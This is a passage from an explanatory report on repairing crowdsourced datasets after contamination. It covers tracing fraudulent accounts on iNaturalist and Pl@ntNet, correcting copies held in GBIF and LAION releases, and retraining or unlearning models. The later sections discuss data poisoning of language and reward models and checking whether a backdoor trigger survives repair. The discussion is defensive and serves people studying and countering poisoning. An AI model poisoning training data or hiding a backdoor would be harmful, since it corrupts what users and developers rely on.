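Once an audit finds contamination, organisers can repair the dataset only if they kept enough records of how they built it. In the earlier vote-rigging example, a project that stored each vote with an account code could remove the 100 accounts' votes and restore answer A's win.

Arena can remove suspicious votes and recalculate its ranking. iNaturalist keeps the full history of identifications for each observation, and Callaghan and colleagues list this history among the data available to researchers. Investigators can use it to see who first proposed a name and who agreed.

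It also helps to keep the original upload, the time of submission, and any suggestion the software showed, with the version of the model that made it. A project that later finds a fault in one model version can then look up every record that version influenced. These histories reveal a lot about individual contributors, so organisers should restrict access to them and publish only what other users need.

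### Tracing everything an account touched

One fake can lead investigators to many more. The generated robber fly drew attention to an account that forum users were already discussing as a possible spammer. However, an account contributes more than its uploads.

Suppose a dishonest iNaturalist account also agreed with the names on 500 records posted by other people. If 300 of those records have only one other identification, they should lose Research Grade until someone else checks them. The other 200 may still qualify after a recount. On Pl@ntNet, a dishonest account's votes may also have helped other users earn weight, so the software would have to recalculate those weights.

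Removing all of an account's records at once is quick but may destroy honest work. Someone who retouched one photograph may have uploaded thousands of genuine ones. Investigators could set the account's records aside and check a random 60 of them. If none is false, the upper limit on the share of false records among the rest is about 5%, subject to the same doubt about whether the investigators would recognise a fake. That limit may be good enough for training data on common species, but not for the account's first records in a new region. A random check is less useful against organised manipulation, because an attacker may have falsified only ten votes in a thousand. In such cases, investigators should compare the account with others that voted on the same items.

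### Correcting copies held elsewhere

iNaturalist sends records to the biodiversity database GBIF every week, and each export also updates the identifications of earlier records, as Callaghan and colleagues explain. A correction can therefore reach GBIF within days, but it does not change the file a researcher downloaded last year.

They advise researchers to record the download date, the filters used and the identifier of each observation. With the identifiers, a researcher can check later whether anyone has corrected or flagged a record used in the study. They also recommend downloading iNaturalist's list of species names at the same time as the data, because iNaturalist does not publish old versions.

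Organisers can make repairs easier by publishing numbered releases that never change. Each new release would list the items removed or corrected and explain why. Anyone with an older copy could then apply those changes without downloading everything again. Keeping old releases lets other scientists repeat earlier studies, but any contaminated release that is still available needs a clear warning.

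LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes AI training data, made a correction of this kind for a different reason. In December 2023, it withdrew LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned web images, after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, it published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. People with the old list could compare the two and delete the links missing from the new one, but the new list did not change models already trained on the old one.

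Somebody also has to remain responsible for issuing corrections. OpenAssistant's organisers closed the project in 2023, after other teams had used its data. If someone found a group of false rankings in the data now, those teams might never hear about them.

### Retraining a model or trying to make it forget

A model trained on a file is still influenced by it after the file is removed from the dataset. The most reliable repair is to retrain the model without the file. iNaturalist does this every month or two, when it releases a new species-recognition model. Loarie (2026) notes in *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* that some species drop out of the model when users correct misidentifications.

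Even frequent retraining leaves a delay. iNaturalist released its January 2026 model on 7 January, using data exported on 16 November. A fake removed on 17 November could still have influenced that model, seven weeks later. The delay can be much longer elsewhere. iRecord, a British site for wildlife records, sends images once a year to the team that trains its recognition model, according to the Biological Records Centre's *Image recognition in iRecord*. A corrected record takes effect at the next round of training.

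Retraining a large language model from scratch costs far too much to repeat for every bad record. But false preferences usually enter at a late stage, so developers can retrain the reward model on cleaned comparisons and then repeat the training that used it. This requires a copy of the language model saved before that stage.

The alternative is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining. Some methods train the model further to make it worse at reproducing the unwanted items. This may work for a distinctive text, but a false vote gives the model a slight preference that thousands of honest votes may also support. Training against that preference can damage what the model learned from the honest votes.

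Developers can also prepare for removals before training. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. To remove one file, they retrain only the model that used it, which takes about a tenth of the computation of full retraining. But if an attacker's 250 documents are assigned at random, they will almost certainly affect all ten parts. Putting everything from one account into the same part helps against a single careless contributor, but not against someone with 100 accounts. Splitting the data also leaves each model with fewer examples of rare species.

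Developers who use unlearning also have to show that it worked. The clearest test is to compare the repaired model with one trained without the bad data, but that requires the retraining they hoped to avoid. They could make the comparison on a smaller model first. For a suspected backdoor, they should test whether the trigger still works.

A faulty model may also have introduced errors into the dataset before the model was repaired. If an app suggested the wrong name for six months, users may have accepted that name on new, genuine photographs. Organisers should recheck those records before the next round of training, or the new model will learn the old one's mistake.
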